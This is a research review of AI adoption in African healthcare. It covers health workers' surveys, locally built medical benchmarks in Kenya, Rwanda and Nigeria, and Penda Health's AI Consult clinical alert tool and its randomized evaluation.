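*Healthcare providers' perception and knowledge of the use of artificial intelligence* (Itoe, Bomba and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 494 health workers face to face in seven hospitals in Cameroon in 2024 and classed 46.6% as ready to adopt AI. "Ready" meant scoring more than 7 out of 13 on a set of three questions, so a different cut-off would have changed the percentage. The differences between groups are more informative. Only 38% of nurses were ready, compared with 63% of doctors, and only 27% of staff without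 access to tools such as ChatGPT, compared with 64% of those with access. Access may build confidence, but staff who are already enthusiastic are also more likely to seek out the tools.

Losing work was the most common worry in those hospitals, where 308 of the 494 named it as a main challenge. Senior doctors seem less worried about it. In *Artificial intelligence awareness, usage, and readiness among fellows*, Mamven, Oleribe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 members of the West African College of Physicians, which trains specialists, and only 20% listed job losses among their concerns. That survey asked different questions, mainly about AI in medical education, but the contrast suggests that a developer who consults only senior doctors may miss what worries nurses most.

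Nearly all the physicians (98%) thought AI could improve medical education, but only 19% used or encountered it often. Nearly two-thirds of those who answered a question on access said that AI tools weren't readily available to them, and about half of the sample complained of poor internet connections, so low use doesn't show that the physicians' answers were insincere. Still, the share who thought AI could help doesn't predict how many will adopt it.

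### Judging a tool before using it

Asiedu and colleagues inadvertently showed how hard it is to judge medical advice just by reading it. They asked respondents to imagine having fever, headache, night sweats and vomiting for three days, then showed them a real chatbot's answer. The answer listed infections such as flu, strep throat and pneumonia, as well as food poisoning, side effects of medicines, autoimmune disease and cancer, but not malaria, an obvious possibility in much of Africa. Even so, 79% said that their diagnosis was on the list, and 61% rated the answer completely accurate.

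Some may have counted malaria as an infection, though the chatbot specified "bacterial or viral" and malaria is caused by a parasite. The respondents' trust in this answer was unwarranted, and they could not have learned this from the screen. The researchers warn that these ratings measure people's impressions, not the chatbot's accuracy. Developers should therefore not use such ratings to decide whether a tool is safe.

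Enthusiasm is also a poor sign of knowledge among healthcare professionals. *Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge* (Abedin, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between how excited people were about AI and how well informed they felt, in a mostly German sample of 148.

People who have tried a tool have more to say about it, but they aren't necessarily more critical. In *Spotlighting healthcare frontline workers´ perceptions on artificial intelligence across the globe*, Lima, Trocoli-couto and colleagues (2025) compiled feedback from 191 health workers who had tried AI tools in pilots funded by the Gates Foundation. Nine evaluators rated 75% of the responses as enthusiastic and 3% as sceptical. In Africa, 89% were enthusiastic. The pilot projects collected this feedback on their own tools, so some health workers may have been positive out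 of politeness.

The comments are more useful than the scores. Health workers in Malawi tried a tool that answers questions about disease surveillance. They liked that it understood misspelt questions, but found it slow and wordy ("the tool answers like a politician") and wanted it to support local languages. A developer can act on each of these complaints, and the health workers could hardly have known that the tool was wordy before seeing it.

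### Turning a complaint into a requirement

Some of the best design information comes from people describing the work they already do. A Kenyan NGO worker told King and colleagues that his organisation used to answer health questions in the order they arrived. If 90 routine messages came in before an urgent one, staff had to answer all 90 before they knew the 91st was an emergency.

A summary would probably record this as "participants value AI for triage", which engineers can't test because it doesn't specify what would count as failure. If each reply takes three minutes, the woman who sent message 91 waits four and a half hours before anyone reads it. A first draft of the requirement could be that a nurse reads every urgent message within 15 minutes, day or night.

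That leaves the team with questions it can't answer from the interview. Midwives would have to define "urgent", perhaps by sorting a few hundred old messages. Women would have to explain how they describe bleeding or severe pain in a text, in their own language and possibly on a husband's phone. The team must also limit false alarms. If 500 messages arrive each day and five are urgent, software that wrongly flags 10% of the rest will create about 50 false alarms, or two and a half hours of extra checking. Reducing the rate to 2% would cut the checking to half an hour, but the software may then miss more real emergencies. A fuller requirement would therefore set limits for both false alarms and missed emergencies.

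"Day or night" may be the most expensive part of the requirement. Software can flag a haemorrhage instantly at 2 a.m., but if no nurse is on duty, the woman will still wait until morning. The requirement might also be met without AI, either by an emergency phone number with someone to answer it or by a short menu whose first question is whether the sender is bleeding.

### Whether people could answer "no AI"

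Asiedu and colleagues started their questions for the public with AI. In the chatbot scenario, respondents had difficulty getting a medical check-up and were then offered an app. When asked what they would do next, they most often chose to see a doctor, nurse or other health practitioner, even though the scenario had made that difficult.

The experts had more opportunity to discuss needs other than AI. Their interviews began with health inequality and how to reduce it, before anyone raised AI, and many called on governments to distribute health resources better. In the workshops that King and colleagues studied, the first guiding question was "Why do we need AI in maternal, sexual, and reproductive health?" and the last was how to make it mainstream. One participant still warned that AI "is not a silver bullet" for the health system's problems. But nobody could have decided to spend the money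 on hiring midwives instead, because it came from a programme for AI.

A funder of AI research may be unable to pay for midwives, and refusing its grant would not provide any. Some participants wanted AI because they had seen how often skilled staff were missing. But a developer can still find out whether AI is anyone's priority by asking people about the last time care went wrong before mentioning any technology. It can then ask them to choose between options that cost about the same, such as a year of the chatbot, a part-time nurse or a fund for transport to the clinic. If most people choose transport and the grant can pay only for a chatbot, the team should tell them about this limit and record their choice where the funder and the health ministry can see it.

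## Building data and tests with health workers and language communities

Teams usually build health tools on a language model that another company has trained, mostly on text from rich countries. They then need people who know local medicine and languages to find out what the model gets wrong. In Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria, nurses and community health workers have written thousands of questions for this purpose. Developers can train a model on these questions or use them as a benchmark, a standard test that measures the model without changing it. Most of this work has produced benchmarks, so the contributors have helped to evaluate models they had no part in making.

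### What a model may have missed

Much of medicine is the same everywhere, but *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what differs. Cancer patients in Africa typically see a doctor much later than those in Western countries, which changes what the doctor should do at the first visit. Skin diseases look different on dark skin. Some children need a vaccine earlier or later than usual because their community is hard to reach. The best treatment also depends on which drugs and tests the clinic has.

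Drug names also differ between countries. The painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen is paracetamol in Kenya and Nigeria. A large model is unlikely to mix these up because its training data includes both names, but that data probably includes far fewer of the words that patients use for their symptoms in Hausa or Luganda.

Getting questions from local people doesn't guarantee local content. AfriMed-QA contains 15,275 English questions from 621 contributors in 16 African countries, and its organisers told clinicians to use only African sources. Yet one of the paper's sample questions uses "acetaminophen", the American name for paracetamol, so the writer may have borrowed from an American textbook.

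Languages other than English are a bigger problem than other kinds of English. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports medical tests of 56 models in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with large gaps in performance between languages, especially for those with little digital text. Tests in these languages need careful speakers to prepare them. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a fluent Hausa speaker wrote questions about malaria, tuberculosis and sickle cell disease, and two others scored 128 answers on a scale from 2 (correct) to −1 (actively harmful). One question about traditional remedies used the word *agbo*, which is Yoruba, and this seems to have confused the models. A second Hausa speaker reviewing the questions before the test would probably have caught the mistake.

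### Masakhane's translators

The best-known African precedent is Masakhane, a network of volunteers whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes how speakers and programmers in the network worked together to build and test translation systems for more than 30 African languages. People judged translation quality in about a third of the languages. Much of the text came from Jehovah's Witnesses' publications, which are available in an unusual number of languages but contain little information about drug doses.

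Masakhane later built other language datasets, and three AfriMed-QA authors list it as their affiliation. But building a translation system locally has become harder to justify. A benchmark project in Rwanda first used a translation tool made by Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan technology company. Linguists left only 586 of the tool's 2,784 translations unchanged. The project then switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o for the remaining 2,825, and the linguists left 2,711 of those unchanged. This is only one language, but it suggests that speakers' work is shifting from building translation systems to checking the output of systems built by others.

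### The nurse workshops in Kenya

PATH, an international health non-profit, wanted about 5,000 questions from Kenyan primary-care nurses, each with an answer from a local doctor. *Designing Trust*, PATH's guide to the method, describes the original plan for 125 nurses to write 40 questions each. In a 2024 pilot, eight nurses misunderstood the task and tended to list questions they ask patients rather than questions they needed answered themselves.

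The team eventually worked with 145 nurses, mostly from three counties. Nearly all were new to AI, according to *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care* (Wanjiru and Newton, 2025). On the first day, the nurses learned to describe a case in four steps, adapted from a method nurses already use to hand over patients. A nurse might describe the situation (a child has had a fever for three days), mention a negative malaria test, give her assessment (she suspects pneumonia) and end with a request (advice on whether to refer the child that night).

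On the second day, the nurses worked in small groups and recorded their cases aloud, often from notes, while a facilitator helped with the template. They could submit more online afterwards. Some ran out of cases well before reaching their target, while others exceeded it. They produced 7,606 scenarios in total, about 52 each.

Speaking let the nurses use their own words, although in English, the language of their training and records. Editing may have removed some of those words. Staff following PATH's workflow remove duplicates and personal details, which is necessary, but they also correct grammar, which makes the text less like what a busy nurse would type. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) report that nobody rewrote the scenarios after they were accepted.

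Next, 51 Kenyan doctors, more than half of them with under a year's experience, attended a four-day workshop. They rejected scenarios that were incomplete, called for a yes or no answer, or were "non-clinical", and wrote answers to the rest by hand. This left 5,107 scenarios with usable answers. Rejecting non-clinical questions makes sense for a medical test, but many of the nurses' questions had been about logistics, administration or a patient's social situation, so the doctors were deciding which of the nurses' needs the test would cover.

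### Community health workers in Rwanda and Nigeria

In the Rwandan project, 101 community health workers from four districts trained for a day, then spent three weeks recording questions in their own language, Kinyarwanda, on a phone app (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*). Software transcribed the recordings and linguists corrected the text. Six nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, but the reasons for most rejections are unknown because the project didn't ask the nurses to record them. PATH adds that the government's health agency had already handed out smartphones in these districts, so the project left out workers in places without them.

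In Nigeria, the speech technology company Intron Health collected questions from community health extension workers, who provide basic care in local health centres. Over three months, the workers used a website to submit questions that came up in their work, by typing, speaking or attaching a photograph, for example of a rash. The dataset's page, *AfriHealth-QA Multimodal Multilingual*, lists 7,289 questions and 9,303 answers in five languages. But 78% of the entries are in English, and only 28 entries are in Igbo, which has tens of millions of speakers. The page lists 107 contributors, while PATH reports 283 workers, perhaps because many of those who joined never submitted a question.

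### How the models scored

| | Rwanda | Kenya | AfriMed-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions collected | 7,143 | 7,606 | 15,275 |
| Questions behind the scores below | 506 | 507 | 3,910 multiple-choice |
| Language | English (401), Kinyarwanda (105) | English | English |
| Graders | Six senior doctors | Six family physicians | Answer key |
| Models | Five, all released by early 2025 | Five, tested in July and August 2025 | 30, from 2024 or earlier |
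| Best model | Gemini 2 Flash: 4.49 out of 5 | o3: 4.72 out of 5 for following guidelines | GPT-4o: 79% correct |
| Local clinicians | General practitioners: 0.83 points below Gemini | Doctors: 2.86 for following guidelines | No comparison on these questions |

In Rwanda and Kenya, graders scored each answer on 11 criteria, such as accuracy, possible harm and fit with local conditions, without being told who or what had written it. All five models scored higher than the Rwandan clinicians. Switching to Kinyarwanda lowered the scores of four models by only 0.15 points on average, but the fifth, the medical model Meditron-70B, produced no usable answers in Kinyarwanda. In Kenya, the models scored higher than the doctors on nine criteria and about the same on the other two. On fit with local conditions, o3 scored 4.86 and the doctors 4.33.

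The way the answers were collected may help explain the clinicians' low scores. The Kenyan doctors each wrote about 100 answers by hand, with a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. The researchers had asked the doctors to advise a nurse, who would already know the basics, but told the models to act as "a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya". In Rwanda, the project paid clinicians for each answer, which rewards speed. Clinicians in both countries lost marks for leaving things out, but Mwaniki and colleagues accept that a short answer may be sensible advice from someone who knows what the clinic has.

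Length probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) found in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* that doctors grading the Rwandan answers only slightly preferred longer ones. The Kenyan graders, however, often disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.55, depending on the criterion and who had written the answer, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This statistic can be low when nearly every answer gets a 4 or 5, but small differences between the models' scores still mean very little.

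AfriMed-QA found a clearer weakness, with GPT-4o scoring almost nine points lower on the African exam questions than on questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam. The models may lack local knowledge, or they may have been trained on the American questions, which had been online for years. Surprisingly, the models did better on questions that mentioned an African place than on the other African questions. Trainees wrote most of the questions that mentioned a place, and those questions may have been easier.

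Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) mostly scored between 40% and 60%. Their performance matters to clinics with poor connections, which might want a model small enough to run on their own computers. Small models have since improved. In Kenya a year later, MedGemma, which Mwaniki and colleagues consider light enough for modest hardware, did about as well as the larger models. The best AfriMed-QA result has also risen, to 85.7% in the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025). Developers have now released much stronger models, so the scores in the table probably all understate what current models can do with written questions.

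These results weaken the claim that large models don't know African medicine, at least when a health worker asks in good English. Local testing was still useful here, because American exam questions could not have shown this. The case for it is stronger for small models and for languages such as Hausa and Igbo.

Repeating such tests for every new model is expensive. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even if graders earned a tenth of what the study paid. Language models can grade for much less, so Williams and colleagues compared five of them with the Rwandan doctors. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, agreeing with the doctors on four of the 11 criteria. None of the five found demographic bias in any of about 3,000 answers, although the doctors had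 marked some answers down for it. Newer models may grade better, but a developer would need local doctors to check.

### Pay, credit and control

The Rwandan project paid nearly everyone involved except the community health workers who supplied its questions. They received travel costs and a smartphone for the work, but no pay for their time. Nurses received about $0.48 for each question they checked, linguists $1.13 for each question they reviewed, general practitioners $5.43 for each answer, and graders $9.17 per item. Paying the community health workers at the nurses' rate for all 7,143 questions would have cost about $3,400, or $34 per worker, while the clinicians' answers cost at least $20,000.

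AfriMed-QA paid contributors between $5 and $100 an hour, depending on the task and their expertise. The doctors in Kenya earned an average of $492 each for their answers.

Credit is just as uneven. The Rwandan paper has 13 authors and AfriMed-QA has 26, though far more people wrote the questions. Doctors' organisations are in a better position to get credit. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for Kenyan primary care and includes members of the Kenya Medical Association as authors. Masakhane's long author list was a fair reward for people who wanted a career in research, but a community health worker would probably find the $34 more useful than authorship.

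PATH advises projects to make sure contributors understand a form setting out who owns the data before they sign it. This prevents some disputes, but a form drafted by the project does not let a nurse change the terms. PATH also recommends sharing data openly. The Nigerian dataset and AfriMed-QA are available under licences that forbid commercial use. Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, has offered 400 of PATH's Kenyan cases for training models and 100 for testing them, so developers without PATH's budget can use them.

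Rwanda chose tighter control over its data. The project published 524 questions and gave the full dataset to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the government's health agency. Researchers have to apply for access, and the decision depends on whether Rwandans will get fair value in return. Keeping most of the questions private also helps keep the test useful. Once a test is online, companies may train new models on it, deliberately or not, and a high score is then poor evidence of a model's ability. However, the arrangement gives the state a say without giving any formal role to the 101 people who recorded the questions.

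### People missing from the data

A dataset made from clinic records includes only people who reached a clinic. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), an article about southern Africa, warns that apparent measures of medical need may partly reflect access to care and working computers. Rural patients often have incomplete records, especially if they have moved between facilities. A similar problem arose in the United States, where an algorithm used past spending to estimate medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were just as ill, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores.

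Asking nurses for cases doesn't remove this problem, because nurses remember the patients who came for care. Community health workers visit people at home and should hear about more of those who didn't come, but they hear only what people will tell them. Of the 5,609 questions the Rwandan nurses accepted, 1,133 were about malaria and only 72 about gender-based violence. Violence is probably not that rare. Women may not report it to a neighbour, and a health worker may not want to describe a case to an app. A model could handle all 72 questions badly and its average score would barely change.

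A team could deal with part of this by setting a minimum number of questions on topics people tend to hide and asking patients' groups to write some of those questions. None of the three PATH projects had patients write questions.

### From a good answer to better care

The test questions were also more complete than real requests for help. The Rwandan project trained health workers to include everything an expert would need, and nurses then removed questions with too little information. In practice, a health worker may not know which details matter. A doctor on the phone would ask, but the models had to answer each question in a single reply, so the tests could not measure whether they would ask for missing details. The tests also could not measure whether the health worker would follow the advice or whether the pharmacy would have the drug.

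*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Sautmann and Schwartz, 2026) notes that language models have done well on written cases for some time, but that fewer studies have tested them with real patient information or in realistic clinical settings. PATH's projects are now moving toward such tests. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* sets out a field study with Rwandan community health workers, some of whom already have an official app that follows a fixed decision tree and may handle unusual cases poorly. In Nigeria, community health extension workers are trying a toll-free line that answers their questions about diagnosis and treatment, according to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025).

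Even figures from daily use can be mistaken for evidence of better care. In Ethiopia, the non-profit Last Mile Health and the health ministry run a call centre where supervisors advise community health workers with the help of an AI tool based on the ministry's protocols. By March 2026 it had handled over 6,700 consultations, with a "resolution rate" of 90%. That rate is the share of consultations in which callers got the guidance they asked for. It doesn't show whether patients recovered, which would require following them up.

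## Designing with clinicians: the AI Consult tool in Nairobi

A language model's advice can help a patient only if a clinician reads it and acts on it. In 2024, Penda Health gave its clinical officers the first version of AI Consult, but they didn't use it in most visits. Penda had rebuilt the tool by January 2025. Researchers studied both versions, so we can trace some of the changes to clinicians' comments and ask how much those changes contributed to the tool's use.

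### A button to press

Before it used a language model, Penda built decision trees into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020 to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year, helped by other concurrent quality work. But the trees covered only the conditions they were written for, and a clinical officer may see anything from a baby's rash to an old man's chest pain. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, saw after the release of ChatGPT that a language model could cover far more conditions.

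Version 1 went live in February 2024. A clinician who wanted advice pressed a button in the patient's record and chose a type of reply. The "comprehensive consult" gave several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, treatment and gaps in the notes, usually with a teaching point. The "summarised consult" gave practical steps in a paragraph at most. Clinicians could also ask for a treatment plan or, from September, a rating of their notes. The software sent the record of the visit, without the patient's identity, to an OpenAI model and displayed the answer.

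Penda added the summarised reply because clinicians had complained that the full one was too long for a busy clinic. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the system's logs from 1 February to 1 October 2024 and found that 61% of 75,519 requests were for the summary and 15% for the full reply. Some clinicians still preferred the full reply for complex cases or for learning. To offer both, Penda needed little more than another set of written instructions for the model.

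Over those eight months, use of AI Consult rose from 4% of visits to 47%. Clinicians used it in 56,050 of 258,106 visits, or 21.7%. The short reply can't explain the rise, because clinicians already had it when use was 4%. Obong'o and colleagues credit training, support from colleagues and usability improvements, but they record no change to the tool until September, when Penda added the rating of notes, which hardly anyone used. So most of the growth happened while the software stayed the same. Use might have stalled without the short reply, but the logs have no comparison that could show this.

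### Why another paper gives 60%

Korom and colleagues put adoption of the same version at "about 60%" of visits. Korom told a journalist that clinicians used the button in about half of visits (Park, 2025, *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*). None of these sources explains the difference.

Most of the difference between the two studies' usage rates probably comes from what each counted as a visit. Obong'o and colleagues counted all visits, including dental appointments and laboratory-only visits, where clinicians had little reason to use AI Consult. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) counted only clinical consultations. The first count gives about 32,000 visits a month and the second about 26,000. If clinicians used AI Consult in 47% of the 32,000 visits, they used it in about 15,000, which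 is 58% of 26,000.

Timing may account for the rest, since use was still growing when the logs ended and version 2 did not arrive until January 2025. Use also varied a lot between clinics. By September 2024, staff used the tool in 80.6% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic and 40.7% at Umoja 2, although both had the same software.

### What the staff said

To find out why some staff used the tool and others didn't, researchers from PATH, the health non-profit behind the nurse workshops in Kenya, spoke to 42 Penda employees from eight clinics, some with high use and some with low. The 42 included 26 clinical officers, 10 clinic managers and four nurses. The researchers watched how consultations ran, interviewed people individually and then checked their findings with the managers. PATH, rather than Penda, chose and approached the interviewees, which should have made it easier for them to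 complain. But two of Penda's medical leaders co-authored the resulting paper with Obong’o and colleagues, and staff may still have been careful about what they said about their employer's project.

Seven interviewees said that clinicians had at first feared AI Consult would replace them, or doubted that it would add anything to their own judgement. Their confidence grew as they used it, and one said it "doesn't replace the need for clinical judgment and skills".

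Other complaints were about the advice itself. AI Consult sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or tests that primary-care clinics don't usually do. Its advice on diabetes drugs and on giving fluids to dehydrated patients could differ from the national protocol. Four interviewees had seen it get a medicine wrong, and one said it had classed a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

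Such mistakes seem to have been uncommon. In the safety study by Agweyu and colleagues, a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 replies and judged that 99% agreed with local guidelines. But a clinician who has seen the tool mistake a cough syrup for an antibiotic has good reason to be wary of its next suggestion. Agweyu and colleagues think a few ill-fitting replies led clinicians to ignore many good ones, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

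The network was another obstacle. Replies came late or not at all when the connection failed or the system hung, even though Penda has better equipment than most Kenyan clinics. Staff disagreed about whether the tool saved time. Nine thought it could lengthen a consultation because they had to enter more detail, while 13 said it spared them a walk to another room to ask a colleague.

### Good ratings for advice that changed nothing

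Clinicians could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They rated only 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. Clinicians who found a reply useless may have closed it without rating it, so the high score is weak evidence about the other 69%.

A thumbs up also doesn't mean the advice made a difference. Penda's staff audited 100 early cases and found many where clinicians had ignored advice that was correct and easy to act on. In the larger safety study, clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of the 1,469 visits. Some of these visits needed no change, but in 362 of them the clinician carried on with a plan that the panel considered risky, even though AI Consult had given helpful guidance.

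In the same study, the panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 replies, and 67 of these (58%) appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. When the first notes contained a risk, clinicians reduced or removed it in their final notes in only 22% of cases. Clinicians seem to have found bad advice more persuasive than good advice.

That may be too harsh on the clinicians. The researchers reviewed the replies that the panel had considered most dangerous and found that in most, the model had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice, even though the tool had not persuaded her of anything. The researchers also looked only at the comprehensive reply, which clinicians chose least often of the three main options. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

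Penda's internal audit found no harmful advice in its 100 cases, but at the panel's rate it would have found about eight. The panel may have set a lower threshold for harm, or Penda's team may have been too lenient with its own tool. Either way, the difference is a good reason to have outsiders check.

### Checks that start by themselves

The weakness of a button is that a clinician has to suspect a problem before she presses it, and a second opinion may matter most when she is confident but wrong. Korom told Park that clinicians often felt they didn't need help, or had no time to read a block of text.

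Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs a check without a button press whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record and moves on. These parts are the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The software sends the model everything in the record up to that point, along with Penda's written instructions. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action for the clinician to consider.

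Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious safety problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but she can leave her plan as it was.

In an example from OpenAI, a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red blood cells. These are signs of anaemia, which the diagnosis didn't mention. AI Consult pointed this out and suggested looking for a cause such as iron deficiency, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. If she'd had to press a button to ask for advice, she might never have done so, since the tonsillitis already explained the visit.

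Automatic checks also change how adoption can be measured. With version 1, adoption was the share of visits in which a clinician chose to consult the tool. Version 2 checks every visit whether or not clinicians want it to, so a high number of checks doesn't show that they approve of it. A more useful measure is what clinicians do after a warning.

### What testing and shadowing changed

Clinicians who see too many unimportant warnings start to dismiss the important ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue. AI Consult ran between seven and eight checks in an average visit, so if just one check in ten had produced a mistaken red alert, more than half of all visits would have contained at least one.

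Penda tested the new version before launch, then ran online surveys and group discussions with clinicians during the first month of use. Staff also shadowed clinicians at every clinic as they used the tool with real patients. Korom and colleagues mention hundreds of design decisions and describe the main ones. The table adds one decision from version 1 and one that only OpenAI reports.

| Problem | How Penda learned of it | Change |
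|---|---|---|
| Full replies were too long (version 1) | Clinicians' comments | A reply of one paragraph |
| Advice came after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient | Testing before launch | Checks run when the clinician leaves a field, not when the patient leaves for the pharmacy or laboratory |
| Acknowledging a red alert set off a new check, and sometimes another red alert | Testing before launch | Acknowledging an alert no longer starts a check |
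| Red alerts appeared too often over gaps in the patient's history | Early testing | A more lenient threshold, though missing vital signs still trigger red |
| Clinicians waited in case a warning was on its way | Testing before launch | A green tick |
| Alerts appeared when a child's blood pressure was missing, though Penda doesn't routinely measure it | Clinicians' feedback in the first month | Penda corrected the alerts |
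| Replies were slow when many clinicians used the tool at once | Shadowing in the clinics | Faster software, with replies in under three seconds on average |

The slow replies are the best argument for shadowing. Testers had not noticed them because they never loaded the system as heavily as a full set of working clinics did. A workshop would not have revealed them either, for the same reason, and clinicians answering a survey might have said only that the tool was not useful.

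Setting the threshold for patient histories was a decision about the standard of care as well as about software. Korom and colleagues say that the model's requests for more history were "not unreasonable", but that meeting them all would have required too drastic a change in how Penda's clinicians write their notes. Penda therefore accepted less thorough histories than the model's first setting required. That was probably wise, since a stricter tool would not have helped if clinicians ignored it. Removing the alert about children's blood pressure was a similar decision, because it made the tool fit Penda's existing practice without settling whether Penda should measure children's blood pressure.

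Penda made the adjustments by rewriting the model's instructions, mainly to define each colour and add examples. On Delgado and colleagues' scale, Penda's clinicians seem to have been consulted about these changes. They reported problems, and the quality team chose the remedies. None of the published accounts describes a disagreement with that team that the clinicians won.

### Fewer errors in the notes

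From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a random half of the clinicians in each of its 15 Nairobi clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", logging its warnings without showing them. Korom and colleagues then compared 57 clinicians who saw the warnings with 49 who didn't. They report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. Two swapped digits probably explain this, because the paper lists 20,589 visits for the group that saw warnings and OpenAI's announcement lists 20,859.

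A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had seen warnings. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These reductions are relative, and other figures in the paper imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with about 57%. The improvement is worthwhile, but treatment errors were still common with the tool.

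The doctors rated visits from the written notes, and AI Consult encouraged longer notes. By the end of the study, the typical note had about 600 characters in the group with the tool and 490 in the group without it. A fuller note may reflect a more careful examination, or it may just make the same examination look better. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. This makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but it shouldn't favour either group, because the doctors didn't know which group a visit came from.

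Patients reported no clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Visits with the tool were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0. Korom and colleagues found the extra time mainly in visits with many checks, which suggests that clinicians were spending it on the tool's advice. When the waiting room is full, longer visits mean longer waits for other patients.

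### A weak first month

To see whether clinicians were acting on red alerts, Penda tracked what it called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and gets a red alert. If she removes the drug, the software checks again and will probably return yellow or green. If she acknowledges the alert but keeps the drug, the visit counts as left in red.

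At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw warnings left about as many problems in place as those who didn't. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower and diagnostic errors 6.4% lower in the group with the tool, but both differences could have been due to chance.

Some clinicians may not have seen the alerts at all, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen. During this month, an infant with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This advice could have helped, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen it. Penda's review of safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

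Penda reviewed the red alerts and found that most were sound, so from March it put more effort into getting clinicians to act on them. Each clinic had a "peer champion", a respected colleague who showed others how to use the tool and gave weekly feedback. At training meetings, senior staff presented real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved the patient's care. Managers offered individual coaching. Penda also sent each clinician in the group their own left-in-red rate and their decile among colleagues.

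User-centred design usually means fitting the tool to the work, but Penda also coached clinicians to change some of how they worked to suit the tool. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, which was too late for any warning to matter. Penda taught them to write during the visit and to wait for the tool's check before taking the next step.

After these efforts began, the left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

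### Co-design or coaching?

The timing suggests that the coaching helped, as does the experience with version 1, when use grew more than tenfold while the tool itself barely changed. Korom and colleagues consider active deployment, their name for the coaching, measurement and recognition, one of three reasons the project worked, along with a capable model and a design that suited the clinic.

But Penda also repaired the tool during the first month. By March it was faster, gave fewer pointless warnings and displayed its alerts more reliably, and clinicians had had several weeks of practice. All of this happened to the same people at about the same time, so the random assignment shows the effect of the whole package compared with no visible tool, but not how much each part contributed. Even the improvement in errors from one period to the next is less certain than it looks, because the margins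 of error overlap.

In a later trial, Agweyu and colleagues tested version 2 without adding incentives. Clinicians fully followed the advice in red alerts in 19.5% of 1,000 reviewed cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%. This suggests that clinicians may heed a well-designed tool without special pressure. However, the trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some of its clinicians had probably just received the coaching.

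The repairs to the tool and the coaching most likely depended on each other. Coaching can't help a clinician whose alert arrives after the patient has left, and in the first month the tool had little effect even though clinicians had helped refine it. Penda could have separated the two effects by giving every clinician the repaired tool and coaching a randomly chosen half. Measuring what co-design contributed would be harder, because it would require comparing the tool with a version built without the clinicians' comments, which nobody has done.

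### Rankings and trust

A clinician may clear a red alert because she thinks it is right, or because she knows that her rate will appear in a ranking. The left-in-red rate falls in both cases. Trust means being willing to rely on the tool, and it is warranted only where the tool is reliable. Clinicians can comply with a target without trusting the tool, even if the tool is unreliable.

There is reasonable evidence that clinicians did more than improve their scores. The independent doctors found fewer errors in the clinicians' notes, and the colours mostly matched the doctors' judgement. When the last check on a diagnosis was red, the doctors found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, compared with 21% when it was green. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool but barely changed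 in the other group.

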